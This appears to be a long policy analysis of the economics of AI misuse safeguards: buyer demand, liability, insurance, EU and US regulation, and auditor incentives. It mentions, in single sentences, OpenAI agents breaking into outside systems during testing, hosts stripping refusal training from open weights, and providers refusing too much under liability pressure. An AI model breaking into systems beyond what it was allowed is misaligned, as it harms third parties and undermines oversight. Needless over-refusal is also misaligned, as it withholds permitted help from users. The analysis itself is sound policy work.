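The dispute concerns what a customer may do under its contract, so it is weak evidence about filters that block help with fraud or weapons. It is also unusual, because most buyers who dislike a restriction can only take their business elsewhere. But it shows that a developer may keep a restriction at considerable cost, and that a buyer can penalise the developer for it well beyond the loss of one contract.

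### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must tell investors what could hurt its business. Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026, which gave it a reason to explain how its safety decisions affect sales.

Anthropic warns of "significant reputational harm" from the government dispute, however the case ends. According to Nolan, it also warns that customers may delay purchases, decide not to buy or demand extra protection in their contracts. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a broader warning that the company's position on safety could bring political backlash and disproportionate regulation.

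The data-retention rule appears in the prospectus too. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the document, lists the rule among possible reasons why Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, along with unpopular models, a strong competitor from OpenAI and seasonal effects. Growth was slow only by the company's own standards, since revenue still rose 45% in three months, to $16.8 billion. Nobody outside the company can say how much revenue the rule cost, but a misuse safeguard that puts off regulated buyers could plausibly have reduced sales.

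Anthropic also counts misuse itself as a business risk, and Nolan notes that it names malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure. But the prospectus is written for shareholders, and Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticises it for including little about the risks to everyone else. As with b in Tsoy's formula, harm to strangers matters in such a document mainly when the company bears some of the cost.

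Anthropic still has some freedom to spend money on safeguards that protect strangers. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects. A company controlled by Anthropic's founders will also hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Investors who thought the safeguards too expensive would find it hard to force Anthropic to cut them.

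### Where the buyers' money goes

Business demand reaches some misuse safeguards because they happen to protect the buyer as well.

| Safeguard | What a typical business buyer gets from it | Likely effect of buyers' demands |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Fewer embarrassing answers in its own product | Support, until harmless requests start to fail |
| Monitoring of the buyer's own accounts | Warning of stolen logins and misconduct by staff | Support, if the buyer controls the data |
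| Filters against hacking | Some protection, but refusals for its security team | Pressure for looser filters or exemptions |
| Filters against weapons help | Almost nothing, and very few false refusals | Little pressure either way |
| Investigation of other customers | Almost nothing | No funding |
| Identity checks on other customers | Almost nothing | No funding |

The gap between the second row and the last two is smaller at a large developer than it looks. Once Anthropic has built a system that detects stolen logins for banks, it can use much of the same technology to monitor accounts that banks don't care about. The banks' business then helps pay for the software, but someone still has to investigate the flagged accounts, and the banks have no reason to pay for that work. A small host that sells cheap access to individual programmers has no bank customers, so it may never build the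 system.

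## Liability and insurance

The banks that negotiated with Anthropic had no reason to pay for investigations of other customers' accounts. A law that makes providers compensate victims gives providers a reason to fund those investigations. They must pay for harm to strangers whether or not buyers notice their safeguards, so liability can work where informing buyers does not. Zhang and colleagues find that liability matters most where buyers understand quality least. In the laboratory repair market, liability protected customers far better than any other rule.

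*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) compares the two main liability rules. Under strict liability, whoever causes an accident pays for it, however careful they were. Under negligence, they pay only if they took less care than the law requires.

Suppose a fraudster uses a model to trick a pensioner out of their savings. Under strict liability, the model's provider would owe the pensioner the money even if its filter was excellent and the fraudster got past it. Under negligence, the pensioner would have to show that the provider's safeguards fell below a reasonable standard, for example because nobody had read the alerts about the fraudster's account. The fraudster is liable under both rules, but victims can rarely find the fraudster or recover anything.

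Strict liability makes a safeguard pay for itself only if

drop in the yearly chance of harm × share of cases in which victims win × the smaller of the damage and the provider's assets

is larger than the safeguard's yearly cost. To win, victims have to trace the harm to a provider, and the court has to accept that the provider helped to cause it even though a criminal chose to do it.

### Tracing the harm

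A gunman's chat history may survive on a phone or in the provider's records. Fraudulent emails are harder to trace to a provider, and so are attacks that use open-weight models, which may run on any of dozens of hosts or on the attacker's own machine.

Liability can also discourage record-keeping. Stored conversations let a provider spot an attack spread over hundreds of requests, but they are also the evidence a plaintiff would need. A provider that deletes them all is harder to sue, unless courts treat the missing records as carelessness.

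### When a criminal stands between provider and victim

American courts ask whether the harm was a foreseeable result of the defendant's carelessness. A later act by someone else, called a superseding cause, can relieve the defendant of liability. However, *Operational Agency* (2026) cites a standard summary of American law under which an act does not do this if it falls within the risk the defendant created. A landlord who ignores a broken front-door lock may be liable for a burglary, because the lock is meant to keep burglars out. The same reasoning could apply to a missing misuse filter. *Operational Agency* accepts that a malicious prompt can be a superseding cause, but also that a developer that carelessly built an easily exploited tool may still share the liability.

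*Acting with AI* (2026) argues that foreseeability fits language models badly, since no developer can predict which false statement a model will make. Foreseeability seems easier to apply to misuse, because a developer knows that some customers will turn out to be fraudsters, even if it cannot know which ones, and its usage policy forbids fraud for that reason. Dividing the blame among several parties is still hard, as the same paper points out. With misuse, these could include the developer, the host, the app maker and the criminal.

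Several pending cases raise these questions. By early September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits over consumer harm and wrongful death, according to *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026). Thirty new suits concerned a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, which the plaintiffs say the company could have prevented (see also *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School*, Claims Journal, 2026). In August, a survivor of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (*FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*, Sutton, 2026). A suit described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* alleges that ChatGPT gave a woman in North Carolina a personalised plan for killing her husband.

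OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss one of the Florida suits. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It has also invoked free speech as a defense, which a victim's widow disputes, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. No court appears to have ruled yet on causation in a suit by someone a chatbot user harmed.

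The first of these defences could favour providers that never look for misuse. A provider with many investigators sees more warning signs, so it will find it harder to argue that it could not have known. Negligence law limits the advantage of not looking when courts also ask what a reasonable company would have found out.

Congress has considered both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would have let people sue developers under federal product liability law. The RISE Act, also from 2025, would have shielded developers from some suits over errors when professionals such as doctors use their models, but it would have done little to protect a developer whose user committed a crime. Neither bill passed that year.

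### What European law covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Software counts as a product even if customers use it only over the internet, and the directive's explanatory notes say the law should treat AI providers as manufacturers.

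Victims still have to show that the product was defective, meaning it lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider foreseeable use, which includes some misuse, but the European Union's examples are a child and a machine operator who loses concentration, so it is unclear whether fraud would count. A filter is not defective merely because a competitor has a better one. A provider could also argue that a model's dangerous answer is information, which does not count as a product.

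If a court finds the safeguards defective, a criminal's part in the harm does not reduce what the provider owes the victim. The provider therefore largely loses the excuse that somebody else chose to commit the crime, but the victim still has to show that the defect caused the harm.

The directive also helps reveal the quality of safeguards that buyers cannot see. A victim with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the provider to disclose evidence, and the court presumes a defect if the provider does not comply. A plaintiff could therefore learn how many investigators a company employs, which ordinary customers cannot find out. But the provider must disclose only evidence it has, so a host that keeps no logs has none to disclose.

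The biggest gap is in the kinds of damage covered:

| Misuse | Typical damage | Does the directive cover this damage? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack with a biological weapon | Death and injury | Yes |
| Malware on a home computer | Destroyed private files | Yes |
| Fraud | Lost money | No |
| Break-in at a company | Corrupted business data | No |
| Sexualised fake images | Loss of privacy, sometimes psychological illness | Only medically recognised illness |

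ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for companies that sell AI agents under their own brand, which are liable without fault for injuries but not for lost money. Fraud victims can still sue under national law, but they usually have to prove fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. The parliament's centrist groups disagreed in October over whether to bring such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

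Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. Somebody who publishes a model's weights as a hobby is therefore exempt, while a company that releases weights to promote its paid services has a weaker case. A host that charges for access is not exempt, and the directive treats it as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the model, for example by removing the refusal training. Much of the liability for open-weight models may therefore fall on hosts, which often have the least money to pay damages.

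### Providers with little to lose

A defendant is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full award. Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm. They can lose only $30,000, so they take precautions as if the harm were only $30,000.

Suppose misuse of a model could cause $500 million of damage. The chance of this is 2% a year without a safety programme and 1% with one. The programme costs $2 million a year, as in the earlier example, and prevents $5 million of expected damage a year, so it is worth having. In this example, victims always win, and negligence law requires the programme.

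| Expected yearly cost to the provider, in $ million | Large developer, assets of $10 billion | Mid-sized provider, assets of $150 million | Small host, assets of $0.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, with the programme | 7.0 | 3.5 | 2.005 |
| Strict liability, without it | 10.0 | 3.0 | 0.01 |
| Negligence, with the programme | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Negligence, without it | 10.0 | 3.0 | 0.01 |

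Under either rule, the large developer keeps the programme and the small host drops it. The host drops it because this saves $2 million and adds only $5,000 to its expected liability under strict liability, or $10,000 under negligence.

The mid-sized provider keeps the programme only under a negligence rule, because a provider that meets the negligence standard owes nothing. Under strict liability, it would still have a 1% chance of losing everything even with the programme. In this example, a provider needs at least $200 million in assets to have reason to keep the programme under strict liability, but only $100 million under negligence. Shavell shows more generally that limited assets undermine negligence less than strict liability.

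The small host may drop even a cheap filter. If it spends $500,000 a year on computing, a filter that adds 1% costs it $5,000. If the filter reduced the chance of disaster from 2% to 1.5%, it would save the host only $2,500 in expected liability. The host would need more than $1 million in assets for liability to give it a reason to keep the filter.

The example exaggerates the danger at a small host, which has fewer users and so probably fewer misusers, but misusers whom other providers turn away may gather there. A company can also make itself judgment-proof on purpose by renting its hardware and paying out its profits, or by putting its riskiest business in a subsidiary with little money.

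Large developers can also escape liability if victims rarely win. If only a third of claims succeed, the programme saves the large developer $1.7 million in expected payments under strict liability, which is less than the programme costs. Under negligence it saves $3.3 million, so the developer would keep it. For fraud, the share is probably much smaller than a third. If 20,000 people each lose $500, their losses total $10 million, but hardly any would hire a lawyer, even if they knew which model the fraudster had used.

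### Who buys insurance

An insurer that expects to pay for misuse has a reason to ask about safeguards, and it can afford to check them more thoroughly than a single customer can. But a small host has little reason to buy a policy. At a fair price, full cover for a 2% chance of $500 million in damage would cost $10 million a year, while the host's expected payment without insurance is $10,000. Almost all of the premium would cover losses that victims would otherwise bear.

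Information on what insurance small hosts buy does not seem to be public. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) cites Erin Kenneally, who founded a company that supplies insurers with evidence about AI risks. She says that most businesses have no policy written for AI, and she believes many have lost cover they used to have.

Ordinary business policies covered AI losses mostly by accident, because nothing in them excluded such losses (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). In January 2026, the organisation that drafts standard policy wording for American insurers introduced optional clauses that exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three of them, including one for product liability. More insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the clauses, but it may not become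 clear how many policies will contain them until customers renew.

Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force by August and no replacement product from insurers in the state-regulated market. Some British insurers have instead written AI cover into their policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

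Insurers have little loss history, and Lyons adds that one AI error can produce thousands of identical claims at once. Misuse carries the same risk, because a jailbreak that works once may work for every fraudster who reads about it.

An insurance exclusion for AI misuse does not weaken a rich developer's incentive to maintain safeguards, because the developer pays for the whole loss itself. But it removes the insurer as an outside inspector and leaves the victims of an insolvent provider with nobody to claim from.

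### What an insurer can check

Insurance makes a company more careful only if the insurer can see how careful it is. Otherwise the policy weakens the incentive, because the insurer pays for the accident. Shavell contrasts safety devices, which an insurer can verify cheaply, with the training of nuclear plant operators, which it may not be able to judge. A filter is more like a safety device, while the quality of investigators' work is closer to operator training, so insurance may support filters but do nothing for account monitoring.

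AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the start-up AIUC, is the most developed attempt to connect insurance with AI safeguards. AIUC's co-founder told Fortune (2025) that systems that pass the audit could get better terms, comparing this to car insurance discounts for airbags and anti-lock brakes. This was a hope, and it is hard to find evidence that insurers now charge less for strong misuse safeguards.

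According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC-1 includes guardrails against hacking, system misuse and threats to national security. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* describes the two misuse requirements, which are to "implement or document" guardrails against cyberattacks and against catastrophic misuse. If a company can satisfy them with documents alone, a weak filter might pass. Other parts of the standard cover problems that buyers already care about, such as hallucinations and unauthorised tool calls.

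AIUC writes the standard, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. It earns more by certifying more companies, but it loses money when the agents it certifies cause insured harm. It therefore has more reason to be strict about hallucinations that cost a customer money than about help with fraud, unless fraud victims can successfully sue the insured company.

Governments could increase demand for insurance cover. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that they quickly settle insurers' requests for exclusions and require frontier AI companies that sell to government to hold explicit cover for AI risks. This insurance requirement would apply to the large developers but not to a company that hosts models and sells only to programmers.

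### The risk of over-refusal

Zhang and colleagues warn that too much liability can make providers refuse too many requests. Thin margins make this worse. In the earlier price war, a provider earned one cent per million tokens, so a 2,000-token request earned it 0.002 cents. If the provider estimated a one in ten billion chance that answering would lead to a $500 million award, its expected liability would be 5 cents. It would gain by refusing, although the answer might be worth several dollars to a nurse or a security researcher.

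Customers who meet too many refusals will leave, so a provider that refuses a request can lose more than the profit on that request. But this discourages refusals only if rivals answer such requests, and a rival may be willing to do so because it has nothing to lose in a lawsuit.

A negligence rule reduces excessive refusals, since a provider that already meets the standard of care does not reduce its liability by refusing more requests. But while the standard is unknown, a cautious provider will refuse extra requests to be safe. Zhang and colleagues suggest a safe harbour, under which a provider that passes certain audits or certifications faces less liability. The provider would then know when it had done enough, but victims might get no compensation if the audit missed a serious weakness.

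### Careful firms and judgment-proof rivals

Liability could also push customers from careful companies to judgment-proof ones. In the earlier example, with strict liability and the safety programme, the large developer pays $7 million a year, or 0.7 cents per million tokens if it sells 1,000 trillion. The small host has no programme, sells 5 trillion tokens and faces an expected $10,000 in liability, or 0.2 cents per million. If both have a margin of one cent per million tokens in a price war, these expenses take 70% of the developer's margin and 20% of the host's.

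Under negligence, the developer pays only for the programme, which also costs 0.2 cents per million tokens, so it has no disadvantage in this example, though a developer that sold fewer tokens would. The objection is therefore much stronger against strict liability than against negligence. Outside a price war, a difference of half a cent would hardly matter, since many customers already pay several times more for a better model.

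Misusers will go to the judgment-proof host under either rule. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines two remedies, requiring every company in a risky business to own a minimum amount of assets or requiring it to buy liability insurance. Both can improve safety but can also keep out small companies whose services are worth more than the harm they cause. A host with $1 million in revenue could not pay a $10 million premium, so full compulsory cover would close it unless the insurer thought its risk was far lower. A host in a country without such a requirement could stay uninsured and sell to misusers anywhere.

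## Regulation: minimum standards, disclosure and certification

A court can punish a careless provider only after someone has been harmed, and a host with almost no assets has little to fear from one. A regulator can act earlier by setting a minimum standard for all providers, requiring them to disclose their safeguards, or relying on an outside body to check and certify those safeguards. Disclosure and certification help buyers who want good safeguards but cannot see them. But most buyers of model access have little reason to want misuse safeguards, and only a minimum standard works without buyer demand.

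### Minimum standards

In "Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing" (1979), Hayne Leland asked when licensing doctors and other professionals makes the public better off. Patients who cannot tell good doctors from bad ones pay them all the same fee, so the best doctors leave for other work. Licensing keeps out the worst doctors. Average quality rises, patients are willing to pay more, and more good doctors stay. But care becomes more expensive, and some patients would have preferred cheaper, lower-quality care. Leland found that a standard is most likely to help when buyers care a lot about quality and improving it costs little. He also warned that a profession that sets its own standard will often set it too high, because that keeps out competitors.

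A standard for misuse safeguards would work differently, because customers would not pay more for access just because weapons filters had improved. It would help because every provider would have to keep a filter, so none would lose business to a competitor without one.

Zhang and colleagues work out when a standard is worth its cost. In their model, forcing both providers to offer high quality raises total welfare if

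v − ℓ − c > 2F,

where v is the benefit of high quality per query, ℓ the inconvenience, c the extra cost per query and F each provider's fixed cost. The share of customers who understand quality does not appear in this condition. They count only benefits to customers, but a regulator could include the harm that strangers avoid in v. With the values from the earlier example (v = 1, ℓ = 0.1 and c = 0.2), the standard is worthwhile if F is below 0.35.

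That limit falls quickly as the number of providers grows. If 24 hosts shared the same customers and each had to pay F, the condition would become 0.7 > 24F, so F would have to be below about 0.03. Requiring an efficient filter at every host is therefore much cheaper than requiring every host to employ its own investigators.

Zhang and colleagues call minimum standards direct but blunt, and suggest setting them for particular uses. A lawyer needs reliable answers more than someone brainstorming does. Standards that vary by use work less well against misuse, because a fraudster can sign up for whichever product has the lower standard.

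### Disclosure and certification

In theory, sellers might disclose their quality without any law, but only if they lose customers by staying silent. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that the best seller will publish its results, buyers will then suspect the silent ones, and the next best seller will publish too, until only the worst stays silent. But American businesses kept adopting Chinese models although few of those models came with published safety results.

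Zhang and colleagues also review work by Fishman and Hagerty, who showed that voluntary disclosure may fail when some customers do not understand it, and that compulsory disclosure can then help. Another paper they review, by Board, showed that competition can itself weaken the incentive to disclose. A law can solve both problems by forcing providers to publish, but it cannot make buyers such as law firms care how well their provider blocks requests for help with nerve agents.

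Certification spares buyers the work of understanding a technical report, but they have to trust the certifier. If sellers choose and pay the certifier, it may become lenient to keep their business, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat did. Even an honest certifier may publish only coarse information, like the intermediaries in Lizzeri's work. A pass mark, for example, does not distinguish a provider that barely passed from one with far better safeguards.

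| Tool | What it repairs | Does it work if buyers don't value the safeguard? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard | Careful providers lose out to careless ones | Yes | Ignores differences between uses, and fails where the law does not reach |
| Disclosure | Buyers lack information | Only if someone else acts on it | Readers must understand it and care |
| Certification | Buyers cannot interpret the information | Only if a law, insurer or large buyer requires the certificate | The certifier may depend on the companies it judges |

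But people don't have to be a company's customers to use its disclosures. A regulator can compare the company's published promises with its records, a journalist can report that it has fallen behind its competitors, and a victim's lawyer can use a broken promise as evidence of carelessness. This is probably the best argument for disclosure about misuse safeguards.

Disclosure works best if the law penalises false statements and protects employees who report them. An employee who investigates misuse knows whether anyone is reading the alerts, which is hard for outsiders to find out. Companies should give details that would help fraudsters only to the regulator.

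### What European law requires

Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks for advanced AI in 2025. Most risk management was still voluntary when their review appeared in February 2026, but a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements.

The European Union's AI Act has gone furthest, with extra duties for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The law presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These providers must test their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights among the risks providers must address.

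A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) commits companies to measures that will often have to be at least state of the art. Examples include training a model to refuse requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and limiting access to vetted users. This could raise the minimum over time, because once one developer has shown that a good weapons filter can add just 1% to computing costs, it is harder for others to defend a worse one.

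Before putting a model on the market, signatories must also give the regulator a report on its risks and safeguards, according to a summary by the law firm BCLP. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* quotes a further commitment to have qualified independent evaluators test the model. Companies can refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025, but the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they must then show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

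The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese business press report). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. After OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems, a spokesman said the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

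The AI Office sent its first requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 companies (TIC's en la Web, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026). The EU's technology commissioner said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Account monitoring matters most here because it is the safeguard customers are least able to check.

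*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office found them insufficient. The incidents that prompted the inquiry happened during testing, and lawyers dispute whether the Act covers them because it exempts research. The exemption should matter less for safeguards on a model that customers already use.

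This year the EU also added a narrower rule, which from December 2026 bans AI systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. This is a true minimum standard, and it covers the kind of misuse that embarrassed Grok's developer in January.

### California, New York and Washington

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply only to those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. The law forbids misleading statements about these risks, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the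 state and protects employees who report serious dangers.

SB 53 does not specify how strong a filter must be, so a developer can comply by writing a modest framework and following it. But if the developer promises a stronger safeguard, quietly dropping it to save money would break the law. A developer that fears the penalties may therefore promise less.

The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It covers expert-level help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but very little fraud. The $10 million fraud in the earlier example is a hundredth of the damage threshold.

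New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments dropped this minimum standard and brought the law close to California's, though it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and creates a new state office to oversee developers.

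Congress could still override both laws. In June, a bipartisan House draft proposed suspending state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In exchange, it would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would also override state laws, but it would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

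Late that month, Congress looked unlikely to pass anything substantial before the November elections (News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026)), and neither draft appears to have become law since. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. The White House Accord provides for audits but, as Gan notes, no penalties.

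The effect of a federal override of state AI laws would depend on what replaced them. Requiring regular audits could do more to maintain safeguards that buyers cannot see than the frameworks companies publish under SB 53, but suspending the state laws without requiring audits would remove the few duties that exist.

| Rule | What it demands on misuse | Whom it covers | Does it reach a cheap foreign host of someone else's model? |
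|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Test the model, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents | Providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates | Normally no |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Often state-of-the-art safeguards, outside evaluation, a report before release | Companies with such models that sign | No |
| EU ban on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | Do not offer systems that generate them | Systems, whatever the size of the model | Possibly, if it serves the EU |
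| California SB 53 | Publish a framework for catastrophic risk and follow it | Mainly developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | No |
| Federal law | No general duty | Nobody | No |

### Why cheap hosts fall outside the rules

Ansari compares the main thresholds and finds that they all depend on the computing used to train a model, not to run it. A host could therefore answer a billion requests a day without crossing any.

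Some popular open-weight models may also fall below the thresholds. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters a model uses for each token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens for its V3 model, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Newer models may exceed one or both thresholds, and the Commission can designate a smaller model if it is capable enough. But Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on how developers can get more out of a model while staying below a threshold, such as by fine-tuning a smaller model or letting it compute for longer before it answers.

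Even when a model crosses the threshold, the duties fall on the company that developed it and put it on the market. A host that sells access to the model under the developer's name is not normally its provider in the legal sense. European guidelines suggest that a company that modifies a model takes over the developer's duties if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing refusal training takes a tiny fraction of that, so a host could remove the one safeguard that came with the weights and stay below the limit. Product liability law is stricter, since it may treat a host that does this as a manufacturer.

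A host in another country is even harder to control. As 高 explains, European rules also apply to foreign companies that offer AI systems in Europe or whose output European organisations use. But a regulator cannot easily collect a fine from a host with no office, staff or bank account in the EU. Recalling open weights also does little, because a recall cannot delete copies people have already downloaded.

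The ban on sexual deepfakes avoids part of this problem, because it covers the finished system and has no computing threshold. Legislators could write similar rules for other misuse safeguards, such as one requiring anyone who sells access to a capable model in Europe to run a weapons filter. Such a rule would be harder to write for fraud, because an honest sales email and a fraudulent one can look the same.

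### What an inspector can measure

Filters are the easiest safeguard to inspect. The AI Office can send dangerous and harmless requests to a provider and count how many of each the filter blocks. With access to the provider's systems, it can also check that the filter runs on all traffic, not just test accounts. These checks avoid much of the statistical problem buyers face.

To test account monitoring, an inspector could open 100 accounts that behave like those of a fraud ring and count how many the provider closes within a month. If it closed 60, the true closure rate would probably be between 50% and 70%, which is precise enough to tell a working team from a neglected one. Providers might learn to recognise test accounts, so the inspector would have to keep changing them. The inspector could also check what share of alerts someone had read.

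All this takes staff. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the unit that exercises the AI Office's new powers had 36 people when those powers took effect, or about one for each company that received a request. Supervising hosts as well would stretch the unit much further. The office has opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models, which may help it decide what to investigate. Customers will have little reason to complain about a missing misuse filter, so the whistleblower channel is probably the most useful.

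### Fines against savings

A fine deters a provider that cares only about profit if the chance of being fined, multiplied by the fine, exceeds what the provider saves. The large provider in the earlier example, with $2.6 billion in revenue, would face a maximum European fine of 3% of revenue, or $78 million. California can impose up to $1 million per violation. A Senate bill by Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would allow up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). For one violation lasting a full year, that would be about $91 million.

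The table shows how likely the maximum fine would have to be in a given year to outweigh a year's savings. It assumes a single violation.

| Safeguard dropped | Yearly saving | EU | California | Schatz-Warner bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter adding 23.7% to computing | $308 million | Even a certain fine is too small | Even a certain fine is too small | Even a certain fine is too small |
| Filter adding 1% to computing | $13 million | 17% | Even a certain fine is too small | 14% |
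| Basic safety programme | $2 million | 2.6% | Even a certain fine is too small | 2.2% |

European fines are large enough to protect cheap safeguards if the AI Office catches violations reasonably often, but no fine in the table could protect the expensive filter. Protecting that filter would depend on the threat of losing access to the European market. California's fine is too small to matter much by itself, although prosecutors might count several violations. A company that broke its own framework would also give plaintiffs useful evidence.

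The small host, by contrast, has $1 million in revenue and would face a maximum European fine of €15 million, many times more than it owns. As with liability, it cannot lose more than its assets, so an order to shut down would be a more credible threat than the fine.

### How to pay auditors

A regulator with too few staff could license private auditors and make AI companies use them. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) warn in *Both Eyes Open* that paying these auditors a bounty for every unsafe company they catch would destabilise the market for oversight.

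The published version, *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024), models 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. The companies can move faster by skipping safety work. A good auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time and a poor one never does, but good auditing costs 1 unit more. The government cannot tell the two apart in advance. It can pay auditors 1.2 units for each unsafe company they catch, or pay every auditor 1.2 units and take the money back if it later discovers that the auditor missed an unsafe company.

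The auditor's profit also depends on how the companies behave:

| What AI companies do | Bounty: good auditor | Bounty: poor auditor | Payment withdrawn after a miss: good auditor | Payment withdrawn after a miss: poor auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Act safely only if the auditor is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Never act safely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

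Under the bounty, a good auditor loses money in every row. In the middle row it deters all unsafe behaviour, so it catches nobody and earns no bounty. Auditors therefore stop investing, and companies return to unsafe behaviour. A larger bounty would not help, because an auditor that deters all unsafe behaviour would still have nobody to catch.

If the government pays auditors in advance and takes the money back when they miss unsafe behaviour, good auditing pays in the middle row, where it changes what companies do. Even this scheme is not stable. Once companies always act safely, as in the top row, a poor auditor earns more than a good one, so some auditors grow lax and unsafe behaviour can return.

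The scheme depends on the government finding out about misses. It always does in Bova's model, but it often would not with misuse safeguards, because victims can seldom trace a fraud to an AI model. If the government discovers a miss with probability q and pays g, a good auditor in the middle row earns g − 1 and a poor one earns g × (1 − q) on average. Good auditing is more profitable only if g exceeds 1/q. If the government discovers one miss in ten, it has to pay more than 10 units instead of just over 1. It could raise q by repeating a sample of the audits itself, much as the researchers in Gujarat did.

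Bova also compares private auditors with a government regulator that catches unsafe companies equally often. The regulator deters more unsafe behaviour, but it slows down companies whose risks are low enough that society would prefer them to go ahead. Private auditors slow these companies less, because they stop investing where they cannot change behaviour. In the model, however, excessive caution matters less when harm to outsiders is large. Much of the harm from misuse falls on outsiders, which weakens this argument for relying on private auditors.

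In the model, companies compete on speed and those that get caught have to slow down, so its figures don't carry over directly to price competition. The problem with bounties probably still applies, because a provider that switches on a filter for a good auditor also leaves that auditor with nothing to report.

### Small firms and customers who leave

High thresholds protect small companies from rules they cannot afford. The small host in the earlier example could not pay for the basic safety programme once prices had fallen. If every host had to run one, many would close and the large providers would face less competition. Large developers might welcome such a rule, for the reason Leland gave.

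But the exemption applies to the part of the market where price competition is strongest. A less costly rule could require hosts to pass a test of their filters and let them rent screening from a specialist. A 1% filter would cost the small host about $65,000 a year at the old price and $5,000 at the new one, if it could rent one that cheap. Paying for investigators would still be a problem, though several hosts could share a team.

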